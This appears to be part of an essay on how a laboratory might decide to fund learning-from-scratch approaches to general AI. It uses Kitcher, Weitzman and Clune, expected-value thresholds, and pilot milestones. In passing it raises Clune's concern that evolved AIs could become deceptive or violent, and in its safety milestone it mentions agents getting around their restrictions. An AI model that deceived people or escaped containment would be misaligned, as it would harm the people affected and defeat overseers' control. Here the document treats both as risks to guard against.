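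Kitcher also considers methods that achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them. A token investment in such a method may be the worst choice, since it costs money without giving the method a real chance. One ambitious researcher who switches to it can't help much either, but a laboratory director can move a whole group to it.

Kitcher's historical example resembles the timescale argument. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift, which turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks it was good for geology that some people carried on, even if the proofs gave everyone a reason to doubt the theory. Like the famous cases in AI, this example is little evidence of how often such minorities are right.

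Others have questioned how widely these models apply. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised Kitcher's model, and *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of Weisberg's project, proposes one in which scientists explore a landscape of approaches without knowing in advance how productive each will be. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division also depends on institutions. Kitcher showed that scientists competing for a prize may divide themselves sensibly among methods, because those who choose a neglected method have fewer people to share the prize with. But a funder that pays only for the leading method could easily prevent this.

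### Which approach to try first

Someone who can try only one approach at a time also has to choose the order. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) shows that it can be better to start with the project that looks worse. In its example, a company can develop two new production processes but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha is worth 55.5 by itself and omega only 19.7. Yet the best plan that starts with omega is worth 56.3, slightly more than the 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha.

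The company should try omega first because it can return to alpha if omega fails, and if omega succeeds, it saves the cost of developing alpha. The order depends mainly on how good the good outcomes are. The bad ones hardly count, because the company won't have to use them. Weitzman therefore says that long shots with high payoffs should be "prime candidates for early investigation".

Supporters of learning from scratch might like to quote that line, but it depends on the size of the prize. For a project that either earns R or nothing, with cost c and success probability p, and ignoring interest, Weitzman's rule is to start with the highest value of

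R − c/p

When projects would be equally valuable if they succeeded, the one with the highest probability of success per dollar should come first. This rule applies to learning from scratch and training on human text if both would lead to the same general intelligence. To justify starting with learning from scratch even if its odds per dollar are worse, supporters have to claim that it leads to something better, for example because human text limits what a system trained on it can achieve. The evidence doesn't yet show whether that claim is true.

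Weitzman lists several things his model leaves out, including working on projects in parallel, abandoning one partway through, and learning about one project from another. All three are common in AI research. The rule is still useful for checking enthusiasm about a project, because a funder who applies it has to say whether the reward is larger or the chance of success is higher.

### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

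The most developed argument for moving money in this direction is in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019). An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would produce general AI by learning as much as possible automatically. It would need to search for the network's structure, the learning algorithm and the training environments. Clune contrasts this with the "manual path", in which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then combine them. He lists dozens of candidate blocks and thinks combining them might take an effort like the Apollo programme.

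He has two main reasons for optimism. In computer vision, people first wrote programs by hand, then let learning systems combine hand-designed features, and after 2012 let them learn the features too, which worked best. He expects the same to happen to learning algorithms. He also thinks that learning as much as possible is the only approach we know can work, because evolution worked that way. He accepts that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation, but predicts that a good abstraction of it would need orders of magnitude less.

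An AI-GA need not learn strictly from scratch. Clune would allow it to start with neural networks, and he suggests that the part that generates environments could have access to the internet, including textbooks and videos of people. His argument therefore also supports research that uses some human data.

Clune argues that the two paths are "roughly equally promising" and that, since nearly everyone is on the manual path, the field should shift a substantial share of its investment to AI-GAs. He also thinks AI-GAs are more likely to get there first, though he is highly uncertain. He concedes that the manual path needs less computation and that AI-GAs need more than anyone had in 2019. "Roughly equally promising" is his judgement, since he doesn't estimate either path's chance of success.

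Later events make that judgement hard to defend. Language models have become the most general systems, and they don't fit either of Clune's paths well. People designed the network and the training method, as on the manual path, but they used fewer building blocks than Clune expected, and the models learned most of their abilities. Clune anticipated something like this when he wrote that if everything could be learned from a few basic principles, it would seem "more like an AI-GA approach". Counting language models as AI-GAs would make his forecast look good, but AI-GAs would then be the best-funded approach and would not need a shift in investment.

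If we keep the narrower meaning of the term, DiscoRL's learning rule and AdA's automatic curriculum are encouraging steps, but neither system could handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as a language model.

Clune's conclusion may still hold without the premise, because it depends on how much an additional researcher would contribute on each path. In the earlier example, with maximum chances of 50% and 5%, suppose 90 people now work on the stronger approach and 10 on the weaker. If k is 0.05, one more person adds about five and a half times as much to the weaker approach as to the stronger. If k is 0.01, one more person adds four and a half times as much to the stronger approach as to the weaker. The case for shifting investment therefore depends on whether AI-GA research makes good progress with few people and little computation. That seems plausible for learning rules and small environments,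 but not for any part that needs a world as rich as Earth.

Clune also says that even a 1% to 5% chance of being first would justify "corresponding resources". But in Kitcher's model, a method's share of people isn't proportional to its chance of success. The method that was a tenth as promising as the other received 27% of the people in one case and none in the other case. A small chance is a reason to consider some funding, but it doesn't determine the amount.

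His point about by-products is stronger. Better ways to search for learning algorithms would be useful even if no AI-GA ever worked. Duerr and Fischer describe the ideal case, which physicists call a no-lose theorem. Before the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists expected to learn something important whether or not the particle appeared. Learning from scratch has no such guarantee. A failed run might mean that the method can't work, or only that the environment was too simple or the run too short. The pilot therefore has to be designed so that a failure is informative.

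### Invented probabilities and enormous prizes

One objection is that the 5% in the example is arbitrary. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which is about the risk of disaster from AI, argues that people who manage risks usually have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities based on experts' judgements. They can't avoid this by doing nothing, because doing nothing is also a choice.

The laboratory doesn't need an exact probability either. It only needs to know whether the probability is above 4.5%, and a small mistake near that point costs little. At 4%, funding the pilot loses 0.36 on average. The more serious worry is that the threshold itself comes from estimates:

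| Change to the example | Probability above which staging pays |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Success is worth 200 | 2.1% |
| The full programme costs 40 | 9.6% |
| An infeasible approach passes the pilot with probability 0.2 | 7.4% |
| An infeasible approach passes the pilot with probability 0.05 | 3.1% |

If reasonable people's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the calculation won't settle the decision, but they can use it to find out what they disagree about. In this example, the laboratory can make the pilot harder to pass by luck, which changes the threshold about as much as many arguments about evolution would change the probability.

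A large enough prize can seem to justify any project. If success were worth a million instead of 100, the pilot would be worth running even at a probability of about one in 270,000. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for a wallet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* sets the objection aside for AI disasters because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. For learning from scratch, the better answer is that other routes to general intelligence would bring the same prize, so a funder should count only what this project adds.

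That can be much less than the full prize. If there is a 60% chance that some other approach will get there first and leave nothing to gain, success is worth 40 instead of 100, and the threshold rises to about 17%. Ord and colleagues make a related point when answering the objection that their reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil in case it destroyed the world. They reply that, without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two tiny risks cancel.

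The decision also depends on what else the money could fund. In the staged example, the laboratory expects to spend 3.7, which is 1 for the pilot plus a 13.5% chance of spending 20. A gain of 0.3 is a return of about 8%. If another project of the same size would return 15%, and the laboratory can fund only one, it should choose that one, even though the first is worth pursuing on its own. Duerr and Fischer call this comparative pursuit-worthiness, as opposed to whether an idea is worth pursuing at all.

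### If success would be harmful

All these calculations assume that success is good, but Clune discusses why it might not be. An AI-GA is meant to produce something more intelligent than its creators, and he thinks it could make a sudden, unexpected leap. The result would probably be harder to understand than a system that people had built piece by piece, and its values would be less likely to match ours. If researchers copied nature's competition, they might produce an AI that is violent or deceptive because those traits helped its ancestors win. And if simulated animals can feel, rerunning evolution might cause a vast amount of suffering.

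He published the idea anyway. He believes that society is better off knowing about the risks and that technology usually does more good than harm, though he says this one could be an exception. He also thinks that if this is the fastest path, someone will take it. That last reason is a weak defence of funding the work, because even if somebody would eventually do it, more money could make it happen sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

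The possibility of harm can change the decision. Suppose a harmful outcome has a value of −1,000. If 5% of successes are harmful, the average success is worth 45 instead of 100, and the probability of success needed to justify the pilot rises to about 14%. If 10% are harmful, the average success is worth −10, and no probability of success would justify the work. Evidence that the approach is feasible would then lower the project's expected value, while the sceptic's timescale argument would raise it by making success less likely.

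Investors may not feel this effect, since most of the harm would fall on other people, so the calculation can come out positive for a company but negative for society. Clune wants people who work on AI-GAs to also do safety research, or at least stay in constant contact with those who do. In the staged example, this work belongs in the cost of the pilot, because waiting for the full programme could be too late if the leap is sudden.

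### Milestones that can end a project

A pilot always costs little compared with what has already been spent, so a laboratory can end up funding one after another indefinitely. In the example, a laboratory that starts at 5% has reason to stop after one failed pilot, because the failure cuts the probability to 1.2% and a second pilot like it would lose 2.2 on average. A laboratory that started at 30% could reasonably fund a second pilot after one failure, when the probability would be 8.7%, but not a third after two failures, when it would be 2.1%. These figures assume that the pilots are independent, which two experiments by the same team in the same simulator are not.

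Pilots can continue indefinitely when nobody accepts that one has failed. If every bad result is taken to mean that the run was too small, the pilot can't show whether the approach is feasible, so it can't change anyone's mind. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) models projects that funders can review continually as new information arrives. Continual review helps only if the funder has decided beforehand which results would count against the project.

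The laboratory should therefore write down, before the pilot, how likely each result would be if the approach were feasible and if it weren't. Fischer lists qualities that make an experiment worth running, including a clear signal, precision and simplicity. For learning from scratch, the milestones could look like this, with the exact numbers adjusted to the budget:

| What to test | Continue if | Stop if |
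|---|---|---|
| Transfer to worlds made by a separate team, with different rules | Trained agents need at most a tenth of the experience that new agents need | They save no experience after two redesigns |
| Finding a first reward | Agents manage it on unfamiliar tasks without demonstrations, saved states or handmade intermediate rewards | Each new kind of task needs one of these |
| Returns to computation | Scores in unfamiliar worlds rise with each of two tenfold increases | The second increase brings no measurable gain |
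| Comparison with a system pretrained on human text, using equal total computation | The gap narrows as both systems grow | The gap stays the same or widens over two tenfold increases |
| Estimated cost of the next stage | It fits the budget and has fallen since the last review | It has not fallen in two reviews |
| Safety | Outside evaluators can test the agents and contain them | The agents get around their restrictions and nobody can explain how |

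A bad result in the safety row should be enough to stop the project, even if every other result is good. The other rows need a deadline and a maximum budget as well, or a team could always ask for one more redesign. Someone other than the team should judge the results.

One good result also doesn't comfortably justify the full programme. In the example, a successful pilot raises the probability that the approach works from 5% to about 30%, so it is still more likely to fail. Going straight to the full programme would then be worth 9.6 on average. Paying 1 for a second, independent pilot, and continuing only if it also succeeds, would be worth 16.6.
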